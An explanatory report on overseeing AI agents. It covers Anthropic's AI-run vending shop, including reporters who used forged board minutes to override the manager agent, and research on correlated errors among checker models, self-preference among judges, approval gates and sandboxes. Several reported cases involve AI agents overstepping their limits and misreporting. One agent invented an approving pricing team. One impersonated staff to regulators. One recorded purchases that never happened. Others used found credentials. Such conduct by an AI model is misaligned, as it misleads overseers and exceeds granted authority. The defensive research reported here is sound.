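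Adding a third agent, Clothius, also seems to have helped. It designed and ordered custom clothing and other branded goods while Claudius concentrated on food and drink. Anthropic attributes Clothius's success partly to this clear division of roles, which differs from separation of duties because Clothius did not approve Claudius's decisions. Anthropic published no figures for the effect of each change, so its ranking of them is an informed opinion.

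### The onion contract

An Anthropic engineer asked Claudius about a contract to buy a large amount of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Cash called the idea "Brilliant!" and drew up terms for 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound. The engineer would buy the onions directly in January, then settle the difference between the fixed price and the actual one with the shop. If onions cost $0.85, the shop would owe the engineer $80. If they cost $0.50, the engineer would owe the shop $60.

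Neither agent saw a problem, and they were ready to go ahead until another employee told them about the Onion Futures Act, a 1958 US law that bans such contracts. Cash then canceled the plan and apologized for "the initial overreach".

As intended, the approval gate sent the proposal to a second agent before anyone signed anything. But the second agent, like the first, either did not know about the Onion Futures Act or did not think of it, and was just as enthusiastic. One case is not enough to tell how often two copies of a model miss the same problem, and plenty of human shop managers have presumably never heard of the act either. But a human manager might have asked why a snack shop should bet on the price of onions. Even if the proposal had been legal, it would have been poor business, because the shop would have taken on a risk without charging for it.

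In another case, Claudius responded to a report of shoplifting by offering the employee who reported it a job as a security officer at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. Claudius said the job would need the CEO's approval only after an employee pointed out that it had no authority to hire anyone. It evidently had access to the rule but had started negotiating pay without applying it.

People also caught mistakes elsewhere in Andon Labs' network. A customer claiming to have a $1 million budget asked one agent to find new language-processing algorithms, and the agent drafted an email to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology about licensing some. The email failed a human review and was never sent. Andon Labs also has AI checkers read its agents' messages and report obvious misbehavior. To save money, Andon Labs shows each checker only a short stretch of messages at a time, and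 the checker often cannot tell whether what an agent says is true.

### Forged authority

An approval rule also depends on the agents knowing who the approver is. Before Cash became CEO, Anthropic's staff voted on a name for the new manager. One employee, Mihir, suggested "Big Dawg". Another claimed, without evidence, that their whole part of the organization had voted for that name, and then proposed changing it to "Big Mihir". Claudius accepted the claim, confused naming the CEO with choosing one, and announced that Mihir was the CEO. The people running the experiment had to step in and give the job to Cash.

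Reporters at The Wall Street Journal exploited the same weakness on purpose when Anthropic let them test a machine in their newsroom. Joanna Stern describes the test for the newspaper in *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (2025). After reporters had talked Claudius into giving things away, a new version arrived with Cash in charge, and for a while it refused to cut prices. Then a reporter produced a document presenting the business as a public-benefit corporation whose purposes included fun for the newspaper's staff. She added forged board minutes in which the board suspended Cash's power to approve decisions and stopped all for-profit sales. Claudius passed this on to Cash, which accepted it after some discussion, and everything in the machine became free again.

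The trial ended after three weeks, according to Futurism's *King Claudius*. The OECD's *AI-Run Vending Machines Suffer Financial Losses and Manipulation in Real-World Trials* (2025) reports losses of more than $1,000.

The forgery worked because it convinced Cash that the decision was no longer Cash's to make, so the reporter did not have to argue that free snacks were good business. A second AI gives little protection against this if it reads the same forged document and has nothing to compare it with. The remedy is similar to the one for a dishonest line in an invoice. The shop could keep a record of who may appoint or suspend the manager in a system that customers cannot edit, and the software could check that record before every price change, so even convincing forged minutes would have had no effect.

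Agents can also invent authority on their own. One of Andon Labs' agents created its own board of directors and made a trusted customer the chairman. Another, running on OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, made up a pricing team. It claimed that at least two members of the team reviewed every price change, and it gave four names when someone asked. An agent's statement that someone approved an action is therefore poor evidence of approval, and an organization needs a record from the approver.

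### Later shops

Andon Labs has since given agents larger businesses to run, and newer models have done better in some respects. Before a Fortune conference in June 2026, about 25 of the magazine's editors and reporters tried to trick Andon Labs' agent Vendo, which was buying supplies for the event. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that one editor forged a letter on hotel letterhead, naming senior Fortune staff, and told Vendo to treat the request as official. Vendo rejected it, but may have objected to the goods rather than the letter, since Andon Labs' cofounder, Lukas Petersson, expressed relief that it was not easy to get illegal goods from an AI. The rejection is therefore weak evidence of progress since the newsroom trial, and a forged request for something harmless would have been a better test.

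Vendo did worse when dozens of requests arrived at once. It lost track of several orders, recorded items as bought when they had not been, and then ordered everything the night before the conference. Petersson says humans could not run the office vending machine much better, but offers no figures, and concedes that agents struggle more as a business gets more complicated.

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened a shop in San Francisco run by a Claude-based agent called Luna, with a budget of $100,000. By September $60,000 remained, according to an SFGate report quoted in Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026), and people still had to approve Luna's decisions.

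Luna's authority over its staff was also weak. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that one employee arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had written a staff handbook with rules on lateness, but the handbook was no longer in its memory. *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* (Barmann, 2026) says that Luna took months to act, and did so only after people reminded it. An instruction in a long Claude Code conversation can be lost in the same way. Luna also approved a snack run on the company card and then withdrew permission in a message, but the card still worked and the employee bought the snacks anyway.

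Luna recommended dismissing the employee, and people reviewed the recommendation and carried it out, according to *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026). Andon Labs, the staff's legal employer, has promised that nobody's livelihood will depend on an AI's judgment alone, at least for now.

An AI agent at a Stockholm café that Andon Labs runs with Google's Gemini impersonated two employees in emails to city regulators, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed*. People had deceived the newsroom agent about who was in charge, but here the agent itself misled officials. A rule that covered only its spending would not have prevented the impersonation.

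None of these later trials has produced figures on how often a supervising agent approved or denied another agent's requests, so it is still unknown whether a newer model would be a stricter manager than Cash.

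## Experiments on whether two models make the same mistakes

A second checker prevents harm only when it catches something the first one missed. If both fail on the same actions, two checkers give little more protection than one. The shop manager, for example, ran on the same model as its employee, and both favored the onion contract.

Suppose each of two checkers misses a share p of dangerous actions, and an action goes ahead only if both approve it. If their errors are independent, both miss p × p, or p². If they tend to miss the same actions, the share is larger:

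joint miss rate = p² + r·p(1 − p)

Here r is the correlation between the two checkers' errors. It is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the checkers miss exactly the same actions. With p at 17 percent, auto mode's miss rate for real overreach in March 2026, the formula gives:

| Error correlation r | Calculation | Both checkers miss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.029 + 0 | 2.9% |
| 0.5 | 0.029 + 0.071 | 9.9% |
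| 1 | 0.029 + 0.141 | 17% |

These correlations are hypothetical. A second checker would catch 83 percent of the harmful actions that the first one misses if their errors were independent (r = 0), about 41 percent at r = 0.5, and none at r = 1. It would also add a false alarm whenever it blocked a harmless action that the first checker would have allowed.

### Shared errors on exam questions

Most of the evidence on shared errors comes from exam questions, because thousands of them have known answers and many models have attempted them. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 349 models on 12,032 multiple-choice questions from a Hugging Face leaderboard, and 71 models on 14,042 questions from Stanford's Helm leaderboard. For each pair of models, they measured how often the two chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

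| Leaderboard | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Helm | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 42% | 13% |

Random guessing is a weak baseline, because some wrong answers are more plausible than others and even unrelated models would tend to choose them. The 60 percent measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both err. It is not a value of r, which depends on how often they err together.

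Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, by 2.2 percentage points on Helm and 6.6 on Hugging Face. On Helm, accuracy mattered more than a shared company. Agreement was about 13 points higher when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, so an organization that buys the best model from each of two companies may get less variety than it expects. Two brands may even sell the same model. One model from Google and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong answer 99.9 percent of the time, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them.

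In the same study, a model that graded the others against its own answers gave too much credit to models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company, because it marked their shared mistakes as correct. It gave too little credit to models more accurate than itself.

A real judge reads the answer in front of it, and Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested judges of that sort. They measured how alike two models are with a score called CAPA:

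similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

CAPA corrects for chance agreement, which is how much two independent models would agree if they were as accurate as the two being compared. A score of 0 means the models agree no more than independent ones would. Without this correction, any two good models would look alike, since two independent models that are each right 90 percent of the time are both right on 81 percent of questions. CAPA also counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for each model's confidence.

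Nine judges then marked written answers from 39 models to 8,707 questions, without seeing the correct answers. They gave higher marks to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between marks and similarity. The correlation is partly justified, because accurate models resemble a good judge and also deserve good marks. After controlling for accuracy, it was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71 percent of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67 percent of a larger Llama model's. On the multiple-choice version of the questions, the small Qwen model scored 41 percent and the Llama model 51 percent.

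Goel and colleagues also found, across 130 models, that mistakes became more alike as models became more capable, even when the models came from different developers. They note that their results are correlations. To show that similarity causes judges to give generous marks, an experiment would have to make a model less similar to its judge without making it less capable.

### Newer models

The models in both studies are now old, but *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) found the same pattern in newer ones. It tested 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and reported r, the same correlation measure used in the joint-miss formula. The last two columns below apply Chen's correlations to two checkers that each miss 17 percent.

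| Questions | r, same family | r, different families | Both miss, same family | Both miss, different families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mix of easier tests | 0.53 | 0.46 | 10.3% | 9.4% |
| A harder test, MMLU-Pro | 0.40 | 0.38 | 8.6% | 8.3% |

On these figures, choosing the second checker from a different model family lowers the rate at which both checkers miss a dangerous action by at most one percentage point. This estimate assumes that models miss dangerous actions together about as often as they miss exam questions together, which nobody has established.

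Correlations between pairs of models can also underestimate how often a large group will all fail together. Chen gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 families, and every model failed on the same 17 problems, or 5.2 percent. A calculation based on the pairwise correlations had predicted 2.3 percent. Seventeen is a small number, and some of those problems could have had faulty answer keys, which would make every model look wrong.

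Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated how many independent votes a panel of models is equivalent to. Nine judges from seven model families decided how pairs of sentences relate, for instance whether one follows from the other. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39. Under the standard formula, k judges with average error correlation r are equivalent to k ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r) independent votes, so these nine were equivalent to 9 ÷ 4.1, or about 2.2. Adding more judges with the same average correlation could never raise that number above about 2.6.

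The panel's majority vote was only 0.2 percentage points more accurate than its best member on one set of questions, and 6.5 and 2.5 points less accurate on two others. A majority vote can overrule the only judge that detected a problem. Letting any single judge block an action would prevent this, but every judge's false alarms would then block actions too. The correct answer in these tests was whatever most of 100 people had chosen, and people often disagreed, so some of the shared errors may be defensible interpretations.

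People's errors seem to be less correlated than models' errors, at least in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. This correlation is between the sizes of forecasting errors, so it can't be used in the joint-miss formula, and GPT-4o is an old model. Still, the result suggests that a careful person checking alongside an AI can catch mistakes that a second AI might miss.

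### Do models go easy on their own work?

A model may give its own work high marks because the work is good. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) therefore compares the model's marks with an outside assessment of quality and counts only the excess as bias.

A model can also seem to favor its own answers when it is only struggling with hard questions, because it often answers these wrongly and is also poor at judging which answer is better. To distinguish this from favoritism, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, replaced the judge's own wrong answer with an equally wrong answer from another model. If the judge prefers the replacement just as often, it was unsure rather than biased. When they repeated four well-known studies with this check, about half of the earlier results were no longer statistically significant. Some favoritism remained. Most of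 the models they tested were small or old.

Newer models can also be lenient toward their own work when the criteria are objective. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, asked 12 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, whether work met criteria that a program can check, such as containing no commas or passing a software test. When work had failed a criterion, some models were more than 50 percent more likely to pass it if it was their own. On the software tests, GPT-5 was 20 times as likely to wrongly pass its own code as code from unrelated models. The ratio is so large partly because GPT-5 rarely made mistakes about other models' code. It was right on 97 percent of the tests overall.

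GPT-5 might do this without favoring itself. A programmer who overlooks a bug while writing code may well overlook it again while reviewing it. *Verification Mirage* (2026) supports this explanation with medical questions about images. Every checker was more likely to accept its own wrong answers than other models' wrong answers, even though it wasn't told who wrote them. A checker might still have recognized its own answers by their style.

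*CSWBench* (2026), a test of creative writing that mixes languages, provides better evidence against the idea that models favor only text they recognize as their own. Compared with human ratings, GPT-5.6 Sol scored its own writing 0.45 points too high relative to writing from other companies' models. It overrated writing from two other OpenAI models by a similar amount, 0.52 points. A different model from the same company may therefore be no stricter as a checker than a copy of the agent.

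In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had ten models rate actions for safety or correctness, either in the conversation where the model had just taken the action or in a new one. Models often rated the same action as safer or more correct in the original conversation. Telling a model "you wrote this" in a new conversation had little effect. GPT-5 rated working code above faulty code 99 percent of the time in a new conversation, but only 89 to 92 percent of the time when it had just written the code. In one test, a model was five times as likely to approve code that had followed a prompt injection when it reviewed the code in the original conversation.

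Claude Code and Codex should largely avoid this problem because their reviewers work separately from the agent's conversation. This separation doesn't address blind spots the two models share. Researchers have also suggested that capable models might deliberately side with models they judge, though this remains a hypothesis.

### A checker from another developer

The usual advice is to choose a checker from a different company. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) tested this advice in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, using 37 open models and nine sets of problems. They measured how much a model's accuracy would improve if it kept trying until a checker accepted its answer. Checkers from other families helped most, followed by other models from the same family, then the model itself. The more a checker's solutions resembled those of the model it was checking, the more wrong answers it accepted.

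But a checker from another company is useful only if its own miss rate is low enough. If two checkers have miss rates p and q, and the correlation between their misses is r, the rate at which both miss is pq + r√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q)). In this made-up example, the first checker misses 17 percent and the organization is choosing a second.

| Second checker | Its miss rate | Correlation with the first | Both miss |
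|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, same family | 10% | 0.5 | 7.3% |
| Weak, another developer | 40% | 0.2 | 10.5% |
| Weak, fully independent | 40% | 0 | 6.8% |

The strong relative beats the weak outsider, and even complete independence barely makes up for the outsider's weakness.

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared such reviewers directly. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 30 pieces of work, including code and tutorials, and Song planted five errors in each. The scores below combine how many of the planted errors a reviewer found with how many of its complaints were correct. Scores given as ranges cover reviews with and without the original request.

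| Reviewer | Score (of 100) |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, same conversation | 27.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, new conversation | 28.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, a lightweight model | 24.0–27.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 26.8–29.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 32.1–32.3 |

Claude reviewing its own work in a new conversation scored higher than the lightweight outside model and lower than GPT-5.4, though neither difference was statistically significant. Starting a new conversation helped Claude much less here than in the experiments by Khullar and colleagues.

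Results differed more between pairs of reviewers. One review by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 found 85 of the 150 errors (57 percent), while two reviews by Claude found 64 (43 percent). The counts for the mixed pair imply an error correlation of about 0.3. However, the mixed pair did not find significantly more errors than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the benefit may have come from adding a better reviewer rather than a different one. The 57 percent was also the mixed pair's best result from several runs, and Song could not check the records of Claude's reviews against the model's original output.

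Claude did better than the outsiders on its own code, but the outsiders did better on tutorials. The outsiders also made a mistake of their own by claiming that features of Claude's tools did not exist, presumably because they had not learned about them.

The quality of the judges also seems to account for much of the benefit of panels. Pombal and colleagues found that a committee of judges from five model families showed less favoritism than its members did individually, mainly because it included good judges and to a lesser extent because they came from different families.

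GitHub's command-line coding agent, Copilot CLI, already offers a reviewer model from a different developer than the model doing the work. The reviewer, called Rubber Duck, gives the working agent a short list of concerns but does not approve or block anything. On a set of difficult programming problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a GPT-5.4 reviewer closed 75 percent of the performance gap between Sonnet alone and the more capable Claude Opus 4.6. GitHub reported no result for a Claude reviewer, so the improvement may come more from having a review at all than from using another developer's model. Since May, GitHub (2026) has also used Claude to review the work of GPT models.

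A different type of model may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested two decision models as judges, and most of their errors fell in the same places as those of language models. Using each vendor's more expensive version made no difference. Shared training could explain this, but so could grading conventions the judges had not been told about. If unstated conventions are the cause, a different checker will not help, as with the unstated rules in the November tests of Claude Code and Codex.

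### Different information, narrower questions and fixed rules

The information a checker has may matter more than who made it. In those November tests, letting checkers read whose job an agent was canceling eliminated most of their misses, a far larger improvement than any change of model produced in these experiments. According to *VeriHarness* (2026), even a copy of the same model can benefit, because it can look up a source that the first model never opened, compare several attempts at the same task, or follow a list of checks that people wrote after earlier failures.

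There is weaker evidence for withholding the request from the reviewer, which is meant to make the reviewer judge the work on its own merits. In Song's experiment, this raised the scores of the two Gemini models by 2 to 3 points but did not raise GPT-5.4's. Song did not test whether the gains could be due to chance.

Giving the checker a narrower task helps if the narrow question is easier than the original. Lu and colleagues found that checking improved results most in mathematics and logic, where verifying an answer can be much easier than finding it, as with a Sudoku. Checking helped less with factual questions, because the checker needs the same knowledge as the model that answered. By that reasoning, a second copy of a model is unlikely to help judge whether a contract is legal if the first copy never learned the relevant law, but it may help a great deal in checking whether the invoice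 total matches the order.

Asking a judge narrower questions is not enough to make it impartial. Pombal and colleagues found slightly more favoritism when judges evaluated one criterion at a time than when they evaluated all of them together. They suggest that a narrow question may make it easier for a judge to explain away a failure.

When a program can answer the question, a fixed rule is better than any of these checkers. In the tests of simple instructions such as "no commas", the 12 judges gave the wrong verdict 9 to 19 percent of the time, while a few lines of code would have got every verdict right. A rule misses cases its author did not anticipate, while a model misses cases it wrongly classifies as harmless, so a rule and a model should share fewer errors than two models do. This is inferred rather than measured, and it applies only to questions that someone can state precisely.

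## Experiments on enforcing limits outside the model

Fixed rules and sandboxes do not depend on a model's judgment, but people can set them up badly, and they can block harmless work. Several experiments in 2026 measured both the protection these limits provide and their drawbacks. In the most detailed one, Jing built a system that prevents an agent from deciding whether its own commands run, then attacked the system with 313 test cases.

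### Four roles for one action

Jing's system has four roles. A planner drafts a proposed action. A gate compares the draft with a file of 17 rules and then allows it, denies it or refers it to a person. If the person doesn't answer in time, the gate denies the action. An executor runs approved actions after checking the approval again. An auditor regularly reads the log of every decision and action, and reports anything unresolved.

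The gate contains no model, and the agent has no permission to change the gate, its rules or the log. The agent can submit a plain command or fill in a form that names the operation and the files involved. The form is easier to check because the gate does not have to interpret a command.

### Approving one change, once

Suppose an agent that looks after a shop's website writes a short script to change the opening time in a file from 9:00 to 10:00, and the gate approves the script. If the approval were only for editing the opening hours, somebody could alter the script before it ran, and the executor would run a version that the gate had never checked. To prevent this, Jing's gate records a digest, a short code calculated from the script's exact contents. The executor recalculates the code just before running the script and stops if the two codes differ.

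The approval also has to expire after one use. Suppose the owner later moves the opening time back to 9:00 for the Christmas season. The old script still matches its digest, so if the approval were reusable, the agent could run the script again and undo the owner's change. Jing's executor marks each approval as used and rejects any attempt to reuse it.

Jing added both protections after tests showed they were necessary. An early version checked only the description of the action. When Jing altered the approved files in seven ways, two of the altered versions ran and deleted a decoy file. After the fix, none of the seven ran. A later version blocked only 77.8 percent of attempts to reuse an approval. Making approvals single-use raised that to 100 percent. Across 31 cases of tampering with approvals, the executor's check of the file raised the share blocked from 61.3 to 90.3 percent, but three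 cases still got through.

Similarly, the European payment rules in *Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication* require the code that confirms a payment to be specific to the amount and payee the customer agreed to. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) also ties an approval to the circumstances in which someone gave it. If a manager approves an invoice and the company then blocks the supplier, the approval lapses even though the invoice is unchanged.

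### Models told to require approval

Jing also tested instructions alone, telling three models (Claude Opus 5, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6 Astra) to require explicit approval before any dangerous action. Each model judged 150 cases five times. The models permitted dangerous operations in 349 of the 447 decisions that involved them, or 78.1 percent.

A model could answer that an action should run, that it should not, or that a person should decide. In calculating the 78.1 percent, Jing counted the last answer as permission, assuming that an unsupervised agent would approve its own request. But the instruction called for asking a person. GPT-6 Astra permitted every dangerous operation by this count, though it asked for a person's approval in 32.7 percent of all its decisions, including those on harmless cases. The figure is a reasonable warning about systems in which an agent can answer its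 own requests, but it doesn't show how often these models would have gone ahead without asking.

The 447 decisions also cover only 30 different operations. Even at the setting meant to minimize randomness, the five answers to the same case agreed only 48.7 to 71.3 percent of the time, depending on the model.

These judgments also do not show how an agent behaves in ordinary work. The models judged commands that Jing had written, and most of the cases involved something dangerous or broken. A working agent chooses its own commands to complete a task, can look at a file before changing it, and usually has no reason to do anything dangerous. The share of its ordinary actions that are dangerous is therefore surely far below 78.1 percent.

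Models can also act less safely than they judge, so a model that correctly calls a command dangerous may still run it. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) compared models' responses to the same prompts with and without working tools. Some models that complied fully with the rules in text took high-risk actions once they could carry them out. *Says Block, Still Acts* (2026) altered models' internal states in ways that strongly changed which actions the models judged safe, but the models' choices of action changed much less.

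### How much each layer stopped

Jing's 313 cases consist of 54 harmless tasks, 74 openly dangerous operations, 122 disguised attacks, 31 cases of tampering with approvals and 32 deliberate faults, such as a missing rules file. The main results include only 117 of the disguised attacks because the other five could not have run on the test computer anyway. The counts below are calculated from Jing's percentages.

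| Setup | Attacks permitted (of 117) | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| No controls | 115 | 98.3% |
| Simple gate that looks for forbidden text | 51 | 43.6% |
| Full four-role system | 36 | 30.8% |
| Full system inside a sandbox | 9 | 7.7% |

Without the sandbox, Jing's four-role system still let through 36 attacks, almost a third of the total. The sandbox stopped 27 of those, leaving nine. A rule based on a command's wording will miss some of the many ways to write it, whereas a sandbox restricts what the command can do regardless of wording.

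The 7.7 percent comes from a simulation of the sandbox. Jing later ran 94 of the attack commands in the real one. Of the 66 that gave a usable test, five (7.6 percent) took effect. The close match is partly luck, since the simulation had not predicted any of those five. Three deleted files inside the folder where the agent was allowed to work, and one escaped the sandbox by deleting a file outside that folder. The result of the fifth was unclear. The best evidence for the sandbox comes from Jing's runs of the same commands with it on and off. In 88 usable pairs, 45 commands ran only when the sandbox was off, and none ran only when it was on.

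The main results leave out the 74 openly dangerous operations. For those, Jing reports a "false allow" rate of 23.0 percent for the full system with the sandbox, which matches 17 of the 74. Some of the 17 may have been requests for a person's approval, because Jing counted these as permission here too. Even so, 7.7 percent understates how much the system let through overall.

The system wrongly refused six of the 54 harmless tasks, or 11.1 percent. All six failed because the gate and the sandbox had different lists of folders that the agent could change, so the sandbox blocked actions that the gate had approved. Making the two lists match could prevent many of these failures. With only 54 tasks, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 5 to 22 percent. Tasks that the gate referred to a person were counted as completed, so the results leave out the time people would spend answering.

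Jing designed the system, wrote its rules and built the test. Jing finalized the test cases before testing any version, which is good practice, but then used the failures to improve the system, so the final version would probably do worse against new attacks. Jing also left out agents that cooperate to get around the rules, so the results don't cover the danger Jing raises of agents approving each other's requests.

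### Defects in the controls themselves

Testing uncovered four defects in Jing's system that reviewing the design had missed. One was that approvals did not cover the file's contents, and another was that they could be used more than once. A third was a programming error that made the gate refuse every request of two types, which looked like strictness in the overall results.

The fourth defect made the log lose records when several processes wrote to it at once. The loss was 9.66 percent with two processes and 31.32 percent with eight. The auditor would have reviewed an incomplete log without knowing it. Jing's fix stopped the losses but made each write about 4.5 times slower. While the sandbox was off, two test commands reached Jing's live system and deleted a protected file, which Jing then restored.

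Errors are also likely when a model writes the rules. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) used a model to turn written company policies into fixed rules for a gate. For a simulated airline, 37 percent of the candidate rules were defective. One was supposed to make the agent verify a customer's identity before doing anything else, but it also blocked the lookup that the agent needed to do so, so no customer could have got any further. A program with no model in it repaired or rejected such rules before the gate used them.

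With the remaining rules in force, the share of the agent's attempted changes that broke the airline's policy fell from 66.3 to 2.6 percent. The agent ran on a fairly small model, and the 66.3 percent figure drops to 36.8 percent under a looser reading of the policy on when customers must confirm a change. The agent was handling ordinary customer requests, so a weak agent with a complicated policy can break the rules often even when nobody is attacking it.

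### Coding agents that rarely crossed a line

A gate had far fewer requests to block when the agents were stronger and the rules simpler. In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) gave small programming jobs to three coding agents, Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode (running a DeepSeek model). Each job contained one temptation: a documented route marked "do not use", a destructive shortcut, a planted instruction to send away an access token, or a recommendation to install an invented software package. Some agents had a page of written rules, some had a neutral page of the same length, and some had neither. Dhuri turned off the products' own permission prompts and, for some runs, added a gate that blocked a fixed list of requests to the service the agents were using.

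Agents behind the gate tried to cross a line in five of 90 runs. OpenCode made all five attempts, three without the written rules and two with them, and the gate blocked every one. In 60 runs with the neutral page and no gate, agents crossed a line four times, Codex twice and OpenCode twice.

Dhuri planned to run the agents with and without the written rules, and in each case with and without the gate. A script error left the gate on in all of these runs for three of the four temptations. (The fourth, the software package, had no gate in any run.) An agent behind the gate could not cross the line with or without the rules, so the experiment could not test whether the rules alone would have prevented a crossing.

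Dhuri's predictions about the four temptations all ended in "no verdict", which is different from finding that the rules made no difference. Dhuri had decided in advance not to issue a verdict on fewer than 20 runs per condition, and there were only 15 because the money ran out for a planned fourth agent. For each temptation, the 95 percent interval for the effect of the rules on crossings ran from a decrease of about 20 percentage points to an increase of about 20.

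"Rarely" here means four crossings in 60 runs, or 6.7 percent. If the runs were independent, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 16 percent. Each job contained a temptation, so the rate in ordinary work is presumably much lower. But a company whose agents faced 1,000 such temptations in a year could expect dozens of crossings.

One result suggests that written rules can help. Without them, in all five runs of one set, OpenCode used an access token it had found in the project, much as the PocketOS agent had done. When a rule barred it from using credentials it had not been given for the task, no found token reached the service in five runs, though the gate had to block one attempt. Dhuri considers five runs too few to prove an effect. If the effect is real, written rules leave fewer attempts for the gate to block.

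Written rules also had a drawback. In a separate set of programming tasks, Codex passed 99.0 percent of Dhuri's tests without the rules and 67.7 percent with them. One rule called for a safeguard against processing the same request twice, and Codex added it where the task had not called for it. The other agents' scores changed by less than 2.5 points. Dhuri wrote both the rules and the tests, and admits that they conflicted by accident.

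### Can agents still finish their work?

In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) measured how much strict permissions interfere with useful work. They gave 12 coding agents 89 programming tasks, three times each, under three sets of permissions. In the open setting, an agent had full administrator rights and unrestricted network access. In the second, it worked as an ordinary user. The strictest setting also limited it to 205 approved internet domains and let it change files in only a few folders. Nobody told the agents about the restrictions, so they found out from error messages.

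Under the strictest permissions, every agent's task success rate fell, by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and its running cost rose, by 16 to 167 percent. Grok 4.5 had the smallest drop in success but the largest increase in cost, while Claude Sonnet 5 had the largest drop in success but a cost increase of only 21 percent.

Seven of the 89 tasks had become impossible, six because they required changes in a protected folder and one because it required a blocked website. Davidovich and colleagues confirmed that the other 82 still had a solution. On those, the runs ended as follows:

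| Outcome | Open | Ordinary user | Strictest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 72.5% | 66.9% | 65.1% |
| Ran out of time | 12.0% | 14.5% | 16.4% |
| Wrong solution | 12.8% | 15.5% | 15.5% |
| Stopped early | 2.4% | 2.6% | 2.7% |

Removing administrator rights caused 5.6 points of the 7.4-point drop in success. The remaining restrictions caused the other 1.8 points and made the work more expensive. When agents hit a restriction, they usually looked for another permitted way to do the task, such as building a missing tool from its source code, and seldom gave up. Some of these attempts ran out of time or produced the wrong result.

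Success fell mainly on tasks whose standard solution no longer worked. On 32 such tasks, it fell from 70.3 to 54.5 percent. On the 50 where the standard solution still worked, it fell from 73.8 to 71.8 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. An organization can therefore estimate the drop before it gives work to an agent by running its usual procedures under the new permissions.

These tasks came from a test that normally doesn't restrict what agents can do, so the losses may be smaller in a company that has already adapted its work to such restrictions. Davidovich and colleagues measured only the losses from the permissions, not how much harm the permissions would prevent.

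### What enforcement adds when agents usually comply

If agents seldom attempt anything forbidden, an enforced limit seldom prevents harm, but it can interfere with harmless work every day. For example, if an organization's agents perform 100,000 tasks a year and attempt something forbidden in one out of 1,000, controls with Jing's miss rate of 7.7 percent would block about 92 of the 100 attempts. If the controls also lowered the success rate by 7.4 percentage points, as the strictest permissions did on the 82 tasks, another 7,400 tasks would fail, or about 80 for each attempt blocked. At $10 to redo a failed task, blocking one attempt would cost about $800.

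That would be worth paying to prevent the deletion of a customer database, but not of a temporary file. The two rates come from different systems, so $800 is not an estimate for any real organization. But the example suggests reserving the tightest restrictions for agents that can do serious or permanent damage. For other agents, a short list of forbidden actions may be enough.

Enforcement also makes safety depend less on the choice of model. With Dhuri's gate in place, Claude Code and Codex made no forbidden requests in 60 runs, while OpenCode made them in five of 30. The gate let none of these requests through. A company with such a gate can switch to a cheaper model without first finding out how well that model follows the rules the gate enforces.

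An enforced limit can help an agent finish its work, because the agent can try something else after a refusal but may not be able to undo a forbidden action. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) tested agents in a simulated airline whose software would cancel a booking even when the airline's policy forbade it, which spoiled the task. Adding four fixed checks raised the success rate of GPT-4o mini, an older, inexpensive model, from 29.6 to 42.0 percent. The newer GPT-5.2 improved from 61.2 to 71.6 percent, though nobody has repeated that test. Almost all of GPT-4o mini's gain came from one check, which was right all 161 times it blocked an action. Another check was right only 5 percent of the time. Such checks added little in a simulated shop whose software already refused forbidden changes.

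Even a sensible rule can block legitimate work. In a simulated bank, Yu and colleagues limited payments to accounts that the customer had named or that appeared in the customer's transaction history. With this and two other rules, the success rate of prompt injection attacks fell from 46.5 percent to zero. But the payment rule also blocked payment of a genuine bill because the account number appeared only in the bill. Success on harmless tasks fell from 79.2 to 70.8 percent, though with only 16 tasks the drop could be due to chance. Referring new payees to a person would allow such bills to be paid but cause more interruptions.

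Many limits also have no ready-made control to enforce them. In *When "Do Not" Is Not deny*, Yan (2026) examined the instruction files that programmers had written for Claude Code in 481 public projects. Only about 4 to 16 percent of the security rules Yan extracted matched one of the product's built-in controls, depending on how close the match had to be. The extraction missed about a third of the rules, so the share among all rules could differ. For the unmatched rules, programmers have to build a control, have someone review the action, or rely on the model to follow the instruction.

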